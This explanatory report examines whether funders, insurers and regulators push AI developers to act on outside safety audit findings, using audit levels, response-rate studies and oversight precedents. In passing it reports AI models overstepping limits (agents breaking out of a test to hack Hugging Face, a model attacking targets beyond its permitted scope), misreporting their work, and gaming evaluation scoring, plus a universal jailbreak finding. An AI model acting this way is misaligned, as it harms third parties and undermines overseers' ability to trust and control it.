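# Whether funders, insurers and regulators make AI developers act on safety audit findings

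## Findings, uptake and the power to demand an answer

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence, organisations outside an AI company test its models or review its safety claims about them. The practice has grown up around frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The evaluators are government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms. One estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) puts their number at a few dozen worldwide. Evaluators report findings (specific problems with a model, a safeguard or a company practice) and sometimes add recommendations (specific changes they want the company to make). Neither on its own obliges the company to act.

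The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards that should stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards across many prompts. It worked across the malicious queries that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI described the result itself in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), so the finding had reached the developer. Fixing such a flaw takes engineers' time and may delay a product. What would make a company do that work if it would rather not?

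### Evaluation, methodology review, audit

An evaluation is a test or measurement: somebody runs the model and records what it does. The jailbreak came out of one.

In a methodology review, the reviewer reads how the company designed its tests, without running the model, and asks whether they measure what the company says they measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, gives the example of a biological-weapons test, where the reviewer would ask whether questions about pathogens measure a model's ability to help someone make a weapon or only its knowledge of microbiology. The reviewer also looks for gaps in coverage and checks the scoring and the statistics. This kind of review cannot catch a fault that appears only when the test runs. To find one, an outsider has to repeat the company's tests, which the Forum calls replication,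 or attack the model with their own methods.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. In a frontier AI audit, the auditor uses deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a developer with a well-controlled public model may also have a riskier internal one. They say that nobody had yet completed such an audit in full at the end of 2025.

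Buck, who works at Redwood Research and posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* combines generating facts, for example by attacking a safeguard, with analysing evidence that comes mostly from the company. The two tasks require different skills, and the problems they uncover arguably need different fixes. A company may be able to fix a hole in its argument just by improving the argument, but a new finding about a safeguard calls for changes to the safeguard itself.

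How much anyone can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an interface, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
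| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
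| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for repairs. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor starts to confirm that the model being examined is the one the company deploys. Without that check, a fix could exist only in the test version.

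### The case for compliance reviews

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an outsider check whether a company follows its framework. They avoid the word "audit" because it suggests legal duties and a more formal process. A company could comply fully with a weak framework, and they leave the question of whether the framework is good enough to a separate "adequacy review".

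They mainly argue that people behave better when they expect a check. Research on ordinary audits suggests this, and employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Reviews also give a board, a government or a customer some reason to trust the developer. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so proof that a competitor is keeping its own rules could ease the pressure on them to rush.

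However, outside reviews cost money, may give false reassurance, and create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They also cite the case of an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to break into Capital One's cloud storage. Companies can reduce the security risk by logging what reviewers open and splitting duties among them. The overall case for these reviews is plausible, but the evidence on behaviour comes from other industries and gives little indication of how an AI company responds to an unwelcome result.

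### Five levels of uptake

Uptake is what the company does with a finding. It has five levels, shown here with invented responses to a jailbreak like the one in GPT-5.5:

1. The company acknowledges the finding. Its system card, the report it publishes with a model, mentions that outside testers got past the safeguards.
2. It corrects a document. It withdraws a sentence in its risk report, the written argument about how much danger its models pose, that called the safeguards robust against experts.
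3. It changes a test. Its own staff start using the outsiders' attack method.
4. It changes a model or safeguard. Engineers retrain a filter until the attack pattern fails.
5. It has the change checked by an outsider. The original testers attack the new filter and report what happened.

The scale ranks actions by kind, not by how much they improve safety. A corrected risk report that leads a board to postpone a release may do more good than a patch for one narrow attack.

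Outsiders often cannot see which level a company has reached, so researchers use a narrower measure and count documented responses. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, defines a documented response as a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company publicly documents and explicitly attributes to the finding. It found no specific and proportionate documented response to 86% of the significant-risk findings it examined. The definition excludes repairs the company does not disclose, and probably also corrected documents and changed tests.

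Two proposals from October 2026 describe what the fifth level requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes giving each finding a deadline and a named executive responsible for the repair. When the executive thinks the repair is done, the auditors check that repair alone, and the audit's restrictions lift only once the status is "Remediation Verified". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds that auditors should compare the system's behaviour before and after the fix, and that testing should restart after important changes to the model, data or code. Checking only the repair can miss a weak fix, since a filter that passes a retest against the old attack can still fail against a slight variation.

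### Standing

Standing is a party's ability to demand an answer because it controls something the company needs. The idea rests on an older account of accountability, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies to AI. A company is accountable to a body, which Kun calls a "forum", if that body can request information, discuss it with the company and impose a sanction. Kun argues that there is no accountability without the power to sanction. Kun treats repair as separate from the sanction because the aim is better behaviour in future, and a company may make changes as soon as the questions start because it can see that they could lead to a sanction.

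Makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility testing because customers won't buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices, and carmakers accept inspection because the law requires it. Kun judged in 2025 that neither kind of pressure was strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. Interviews for *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of accountability gaps in AI, similarly suggest that once someone has diagnosed a problem, the main obstacle is enforcing consequences.

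Evaluators usually have little power to make developers respond to their findings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Someone else has to demand a response or back the evaluator's demand.

### How a demand can work

The bluntest way to make a company act on safety findings is to control its permission to sell. A regulator compares the test results with a requirement and withholds approval until the company has fixed what failed. The United States adopted this system for medicines after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. The regulator must see the findings before release and must also see the version that will go on sale. The second condition is hard to meet for AI, because a company can relax a filter or give the model a new tool the day after approval.

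An authority can fine a company only after the company has broken a rule, and it needs evidence of the breach, so it cannot punish a worrying finding that breaks no rule. A firm that weighed only money would make a repair if it cost less than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With a $50 million fine and a one-in-ten chance of paying, the firm would spend up to $5 million, so it would not make a repair that caused a $20 million delay. Better access for auditors raises the expected fine by making detection more likely. *No One to Blame* notes that relying heavily on penalties can deter companies from engaging before they have to. A developer that expects a fine for each finding has reason to invite fewer testers.

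A duty to answer in writing requires much less. The company must state by a certain date whether it accepts each recommendation and, if not, why. The party that imposes the duty needs the full list of findings, or the company can answer the easy ones and ignore the rest. A reasoned refusal satisfies the duty, so the duty alone guarantees only the first level of uptake. But it creates a dated record of what the company knew, which a court or an investor may later find useful.

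Insurers act through underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. An insurer that learns of an unrepaired weakness can raise the premium, exclude that kind of harm or refuse cover. To do so, it must be able to connect the finding to likely claims and learn before renewal whether the company has fixed the weakness. Brundage and colleagues think audits could supply the data that underwriters lack, which is one reason to expect insurers to ask for them. They also think insurance suits the everyday risks of deploying AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

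Investors, lenders and grant-makers can make funding conditional, for instance by holding back part of it until an outsider confirms that a problem has been fixed. They have less leverage once they have paid. They also need a right to the unredacted report, because under the arrangement Brundage and colleagues describe, the board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators get the full text, while outsiders get a summary. Large customers can bargain in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to write audits into their purchasing rules, but this would not affect developers that don't want government contracts.

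Legal liability for false statements lets regulators and investors use a company's own publications to press it to act. Suppose a system card describes a safeguard as effective, a tester shows that it is not, and the company leaves the statement uncorrected. A regulator or an investor who relied on it may then have a case. They must be able to see the public claim, the facts that contradict it and the date the company learned of them. The company's first incentive is to correct the document, which is the second level of uptake. It can do so by fixing the safeguard so that the claim becomes true, but it can also avoid liability by making vaguer claims next time.

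Publicity can make a company act without any legal power behind it, but only if an audience the company cares about can understand the finding. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives two examples. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested facial-analysis systems on a diverse set of faces and exposed bias, and fairer systems followed. After public concern about how Twitter's software cropped photographs, the company published the algorithm and offered prizes to outsiders who found bias in it. Both examples were chosen because they were successes. Birhane, Steed and Ojewale (2024) surveyed the field more widely in *AI auditing* and found that only a subset of audit studies led to the accountability their authors wanted.

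Publishing findings puts more pressure on developers when the results can be compared. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives developers letter grades, with Anthropic highest overall, so that each can compare itself with its rivals. Buck agrees that comparable results help anyone pressing companies to improve, but warns that they give a developer more to lose by sharing private information. Assessors also have to decide how to grade a company that withholds information. Marking it down gives it a reason to disclose, but the grade may then look wrong to insiders who know more. Some Google DeepMind staff dismissed one such rating of their security for that reason.

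Either side can use the evaluator's continued access to put pressure on the other. If a company needs a respected tester's name on its system card, the tester can refuse further work until the company responds properly to the last findings, provided the tester can examine the repaired version and is free to publish. More often the company is in the stronger position. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes companies that block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. Unless a law or a contract guarantees access, an evaluator who presses a company too hard may lose it.

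### Why a company may still do nothing

The most obvious reason is cost. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares checks on models, on the systems around them and on corporate governance. Checks on models give the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, but they are also the most expensive, go out of date fastest and are the most likely to delay a release. The paper covers internal audit, which is done by a unit inside the company that reports to the board, but an outside auditor would face the same obstacles.

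Release schedules add to the problem by giving outside evaluators little time. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Under the evaluators' own standard, at least 20 are often necessary. If evaluators found a serious problem on the fourth day, the company would have to either postpone the launch or release the model with a known problem.

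Companies also dispute methods, sometimes rightly. OpenAI points out that results depend on the computing budget and on the harness, meaning the tools and control software around a model during a test. In one British cyber evaluation, a tenfold larger computing budget improved performance by up to 59%. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the scoring. A developer can therefore attribute a finding to the test set-up in good faith, or do so to delay a repair. Outsiders can tell the difference more easily if the evaluator has fixed the measures and success criteria in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and if someone other than the company settles disputes.

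Confidentiality can keep insurers and investors from learning whether a company fixed a problem that an audit found. The company may have good reason not to publish how an attack works or how it blocked the attack, and the evaluator may then be able to say only that things look acceptable on the basis of private facts.

Finally, developers may be required only to have an audit, not to act on it. In the most minimal compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the reviewer found. A draft US federal bill, described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, would require frontier developers to hire an outside organisation for regular audits. Whether such a rule leads to repairs depends on what it requires after a bad result. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a member of the campaign group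 ControlAI argues that evaluations leave outsiders to prove danger when developers ought to prove safety. This objection is strongest where a company may carry on as before after an audit, and much weaker where a licence or an insurance policy stays suspended until somebody has verified the repair.

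## How often developers respond, and how an effect could be shown

The Belfer Center study of November 2026 provides the broadest evidence on what developers do with outside findings. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They counted 1,120 distinct findings and searched for public signs that a company or a policymaker had responded to them.

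They classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible safety hazard. They judged hazards by the developers' own safety frameworks, so a company can't easily object that it never accepted the standard. But the count probably misses harms that the frameworks leave out.

Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that Casper and colleagues had set in advance. They found no specific and proportionate documented response to 154 of these (86.0%).

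They also looked for "policy uptake", meaning a response from policymakers instead of the company. They documented it for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. The 14% is therefore roughly the rate at which companies respond publicly when nobody can make them.

### What the 14% could mean

The figure includes only responses that an outsider can see and trace to a finding. If companies quietly fixed a share *q* of the other 154 problems, uptake at the fourth level, a changed model or safeguard, would be (25 + 154*q*) ÷ 179. That gives 14% if *q* is zero, 35% if it is a quarter, and 57% if it is a half. The public evidence does not establish the value of *q*.

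There are decent reasons to think the true response rate is above zero. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before a company decides whether to release a model. If a company fixes a problem during that cycle, the public may see only a safeguard that works. A company may also keep quiet about a patch because describing it would help attackers, or replace the model and never mention the finding again. The study appeared in November 2026, so a company that received a finding in August had less than four months to fix the problem and write about it.

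The 14% could also be too high, because some of the 25 fixes may not work. For a response to count as documented, the company must describe a mitigation, but nobody outside the company has to test it.

A company could reasonably leave some findings alone. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that limited access, information and time make outside evaluations less rigorous and reduce confidence in them. Casper also co-authored that paper. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. A developer that investigates a finding and traces it to an artificial set-up has arguably responded well, but it could publish that conclusion so that others can check it.

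Casper and colleagues could count only published findings, and evaluators do not publish everything. The UK's AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then, the institute had shared the results mainly inside government and with the companies. Companies may have responded to those private findings more often than to public ones, because they could fix problems without embarrassment, or less often, because the public could not see whether they acted.

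The study shows only that outsiders can confirm a response to about one in seven significant findings, which is a narrower claim than its headline number may suggest. Outsiders don't know whether developers responded to the rest.

### OpenAI's account of outside testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes, from the developer's side, three ways the company uses outsiders. Independent laboratories run their own tests on early versions of a model. Other assessors review OpenAI's methods. Subject experts try realistic tasks and judge how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through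 a problem before it answers.

OpenAI says this work has shaped its deployment decisions. It cites one case, the methodology review of its open-weight model gpt-oss, in which it listed the recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also credits a government tester with finding flaws in a product. These examples show that a developer can document its responses without revealing anything dangerous, which weakens the argument that secrecy explains most of the missing documentation.

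However, under the contract terms that OpenAI published alongside its account, testers sign non-disclosure agreements and must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The company's definition of confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever a tester creates or discovers by using them. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result.

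Those terms cover the period before release, when a finding is most useful because the company can still change the model easily. If a tester finds a problem then and the company fixes it, the public may not hear about the problem or the fix. If the company doesn't fix it, the tester needs the company's approval to say so, at least until the model is released. OpenAI points to reports that it approved and that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published, but a list of approved reports doesn't show how often the company asked for changes or refused approval.

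*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues more broadly that developers control the terms of an evaluation whether they only opt in to it or commission and pay for it. The evaluator may face limits on reporting even when the developer only opts in, and also has a conflict of interest when the developer commissions and pays for the work.

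### Oversight in older industries

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. American practice in those industries offers examples of such mechanisms.

A federal meat inspector can withhold the mark of inspection that a plant needs to sell its meat. A drug inspector who finds faults in a factory leaves a written list with the managers. If the firm answers within 15 business days, the Food and Drug Administration considers the answer before deciding whether to issue a public warning letter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades its findings at power stations by colour, from green to red, and more serious findings lead to more inspections. Inspectors return to check whether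 the operator has dealt with the cause.

In finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. When it criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism confidential for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not satisfied the board by then. This arrangement could suit AI safeguards well, because the company would have time to repair a weakness before attackers learn of it but would still face a deadline. It would require a body that can judge the repair and is free to publish.

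The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and issues recommendations, but it cannot require anyone to follow them. The law does require the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation sent to the Secretary, accepting it in full, accepting it in part or refusing it, with reasons. The board tracks each recommendation until it closes the file, and by its own count recipients have accepted more than 80% over the decades.

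The gap between that 80% and the 14% for AI doesn't show that a duty to answer makes the difference, because the two numbers measure different things. The board writes to recipients, negotiates over alternatives and records what they did, while Casper and colleagues could only use what companies chose to publish. Some of the gap would close if someone kept similar records for AI findings. Many of the board's recommendations also go to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which can then bind airlines. The board's record suggests that a body that can't impose sanctions can get a high response rate when it follows up persistently and other bodies can impose them, but it doesn't show that follow-up alone would be enough.

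### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Even a prominent safety decision can be hard to trace to a cause. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, has the fullest account. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

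Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up as soon as a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models and better at finishing hard tasks alone. OpenAI did not launch it, even though these improvements and its annual developer conference, due the next day, gave it commercial reasons to do so.

On this account, OpenAI held the model back because its own researchers tested it and it fell short of the company's standard. No outside evaluator appears in the account, but a lot was happening outside the company at the time.

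In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian government and the United Nations later learned that OpenAI's agents had also accessed their websites. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called earlier in September for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the call. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* adds that President Trump was due to meet the heads of the leading AI companies the following day. Investors may also have mattered. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) sees signs that they were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and thinks OpenAI will have noticed.

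On the same day, an outside body, the AI Security Institute, reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had attacked targets beyond its permitted scope in simulations, and more often than older models (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). This is close to one of the two faults OpenAI gave as reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so OpenAI may well have known the result for some time. But OpenAI had reported that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If OpenAI trusted its own result over the institute's, the institute's finding may have played no part in the decision to hold back GPT-6.1.

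OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had strengthened its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face incident and now demanded stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have failed requirements that OpenAI had only just tightened. If so, the incident influenced the decision more than any evaluator, regulator or investor did, although OpenAI may have tightened the requirements because it worried about how regulators and investors would react to the incident.

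Someone inside OpenAI could probably tell which explanation is right. If the thresholds for honesty and scope dated from before July, the internal explanation would be much more plausible. If staff had copied the institute's scenarios into their own tests, that would be third-level uptake of an outside finding. Minutes that mentioned the White House meeting would suggest that the meeting had influenced the company. The public has the company's stated reasons, a coincidence of dates and, since 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on deception in the successor.

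The decision came a month after the Belfer Center study's period ended. The study would not have counted it as a documented response anyway, because OpenAI attributed it to internal tests. That classification is right on the evidence. But if the institute's finding was decisive, a count of attributed responses would miss one of the most expensive safety decisions a developer has made.

### From counting responses to measuring an effect

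A better count would still not show whether demands make companies act. That requires knowing how often companies would have acted without the demand. The Belfer Center study is of little help here because its records contain only one binding action, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

Even with more cases, comparing response rates could mislead if regulators mostly demand action on severe findings, which companies may be more likely to fix anyway. In an invented set of 200 findings, half are severe and half mild. Companies fix 40% of the severe findings and 10% of the mild ones, regardless of what regulators demand. Regulators demand action on 80 severe findings and 20 mild ones. Companies fix 34 of these 100 findings (32 severe and 2 mild), but only 16 of the other 100 (8 severe and 8 mild). The response rate is more than twice as high where regulators stepped in, even though their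 demands had no effect.

The opposite error is also possible. If companies fix the easy problems before anyone asks, regulators' demands will concern the hard ones, and a demand that helps may look useless.

Comparing companies or findings subject to a demand from a funder, insurer or regulator with others that differ only in not facing it would help show whether the demand has an effect. The best way to get such a comparison is to assign the demand at random. If that isn't possible, a researcher can look for a case where someone imposed the demand on a few companies but not on similar ones.

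### Naming companies: the face-analysis audits

*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, used a case of the second kind. It built on the Gender Shades audit, in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. All three products did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru informed the companies and then published the results in February 2018, naming all three.

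In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs. They also tested similar software from two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The table gives the share of faces each product misclassified.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
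|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and each improved most on the group where it had done worst. The two companies that the first audit left out still had error rates about as high as those of the named companies a year earlier.

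Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have started with higher error rates and improved along with the rest of the industry. Such a trend could explain some of the named companies' improvement, but hardly all of it. The named companies' average error for darker-skinned women fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, a drop of about 22 points. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in August 2018. To have improved by as many points, they would have had to start at about 49%, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

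A more serious alternative explanation is that the companies differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the first three at random, and those three may already have had better plans or more staff for the problem. Money alone is a poor explanation, since Amazon had plenty. With only five companies, luck could also explain the result. If naming made no difference and the ranking were random, the three named companies would still take the top three places one time in ten.

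The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used. They could have tuned their products to those or similar faces, and so improved more on the test than for customers. IBM's own figures are a reason for caution. After the first audit, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on photographs it had assembled itself, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Both are a real improvement on 34.7%, but someone who relied on IBM's figure would have thought the problem nearly solved.

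Amazon objected to the study. Matt Wood, then a general manager for AI at its cloud business, argued that the study tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and that its results could not be used to judge the accuracy of facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. Amazon recommended that police accept only matches with a confidence of at least 99%, and the study had not tested matching at that threshold. Wood also complained that the researchers had used an outdated version of the product. With a newer version, Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

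The first objection is correct that the study can't show that Amazon's software would misidentify a suspect. But it doesn't affect the comparison between companies, because all five companies' products did the same gender task. The objection about versions is weaker. Customers could buy the version that Raji and Buolamwini tested in August 2018, half a year after the first audit had made the problem known across the industry. Amazon's newer version may well have been better. If so, the company improved its product around the time that outsiders began to test it by name.

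*Actionable Auditing* therefore gives fairly good evidence that naming a company in a public audit can lead to a better product. The pressure was reputational, with no regulator or insurer involved. Amazon and Kairos could also read the first audit, so knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to make them fix it. The study also reached the fifth level of uptake for all three named companies, because the outside auditors returned to measure their products again. Megvii improved the most of the three but appears to have said little or nothing publicly about its repair, so a count of documented responses might have recorded it as having done nothing.

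Frontier developers may be harder to move in this way. A journalist would struggle to explain a jailbreak that works only in long sessions with tools, and it may have no lasting fix. A gender classifier's failure on darker-skinned women can be explained in one sentence, and retraining on more varied photographs was a fairly cheap repair.

### Changing who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

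Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had the advantage of random assignment in their study with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

A 1996 court order required many factories in Gujarat to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client, and fees were often below the cost of proper measurements. The regulator could order a polluting factory to close and have its water and electricity cut off, so an honest report could be very expensive for the factory.

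The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. For those factories:

- the auditor came by random assignment, so the factory had no choice in the matter;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the real cost of the work;
- independent technicians returned to some of the factories without warning and repeated the measurements;
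- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians'.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers sent technicians to repeat measurements in both groups so they could check the accuracy of the auditors' reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that just 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported honestly when the fund paid them but falsely when the factory did, so the terms of the job explain the difference better than the auditors' character does.

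The factories also responded. After two years, those in the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others on a combined measure of pollutants. This modest effect came mainly from the factories that polluted most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violators, so a factory slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for face analysis because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system. Differences between the factories can't explain the result, and with 473 factories, luck is an unlikely explanation. The main weakness is that the new system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and repeating measurements. Only the accuracy bonus can be examined separately,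 because it began a year after the rest.

In the experiment, the same regulator oversaw both groups of factories with the same powers. The groups differed in whether the regulator received true information about them. The experiment therefore shows that honest findings can reduce harm when somebody already has the power to act on them, and that this power achieved much less while the findings were false. It does not show what honest findings would do if nobody had that power.

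*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reports a companion experiment in which Gujarat's regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a random group of factories. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator imposed few additional penalties, and average pollution barely changed. More findings about moderate offenders had little effect because the regulator did not intend to punish them.

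AI evaluation closely resembles the Gujarat audits in one respect, because developers choose their evaluators and often pay them. OpenAI also approves what its evaluators publish about unreleased models. Two of the Gujarat reforms would be fairly easy to apply to AI. A common fund could pay evaluators, and a second team could repeat a sample of their tests.

The parallel with Gujarat is otherwise loose. An auditor there compared a number with a legal limit, and AI has few agreed limits of that kind. AI evaluators also publish many adverse findings (the Belfer Center counted 211), whereas the auditors in Gujarat hid most of theirs. Better pay and random assignment might bring out findings that now stay private, but they would do less about the 154 significant published findings that companies, as far as anyone can tell, did not act on.

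Nobody has yet run an experiment that varies the demand itself, and the small number of frontier developers would limit what one could show. If a regulator picked three of six developers by lot and required only those three to answer every finding, there would be 20 possible draws. The strongest possible evidence of an effect would be all three fixing more problems than any of the others. Even if the requirement had no effect, that would happen by chance in one draw out of 20.

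An evaluator could instead choose at random which findings to share with a regulator or an insurer. With 60 findings of similar severity, it might send all of them to the developers and a random half to the regulator or insurer as well, then retest everything after six months. Developers might guess which findings the regulator had seen, or treat them all as if it had, which would make the comparison less clear. There is also an ethical objection to keeping a dangerous flaw from a regulator for an experiment. The evaluator could randomize only the less serious findings, or share the other half after the retest.

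## OpenAI's open-weight model: 17 recommendations from an outside reviewer

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models that anyone can download and run. It had first invited outsiders to review its safety tests, and it published which of their recommendations it had adopted. Neither the reviewers nor anyone else could require OpenAI to respond, so it could have ignored all the recommendations and released the models anyway.

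### Why OpenAI could not take the models back

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of ChatGPT's main models, so it can tighten a filter or close an account when someone finds a new way to misuse the models. But it did publish the weights of the two gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), attackers could then retrain the models to get past their refusals or make them more harmful, and the company could not add safeguards or revoke access. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so people can run copies almost anywhere.

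OpenAI can repair ChatGPT's safeguards if a tester breaks them a month after launch. It had to make any repairs to gpt-oss before release, because later findings could improve only the next model.

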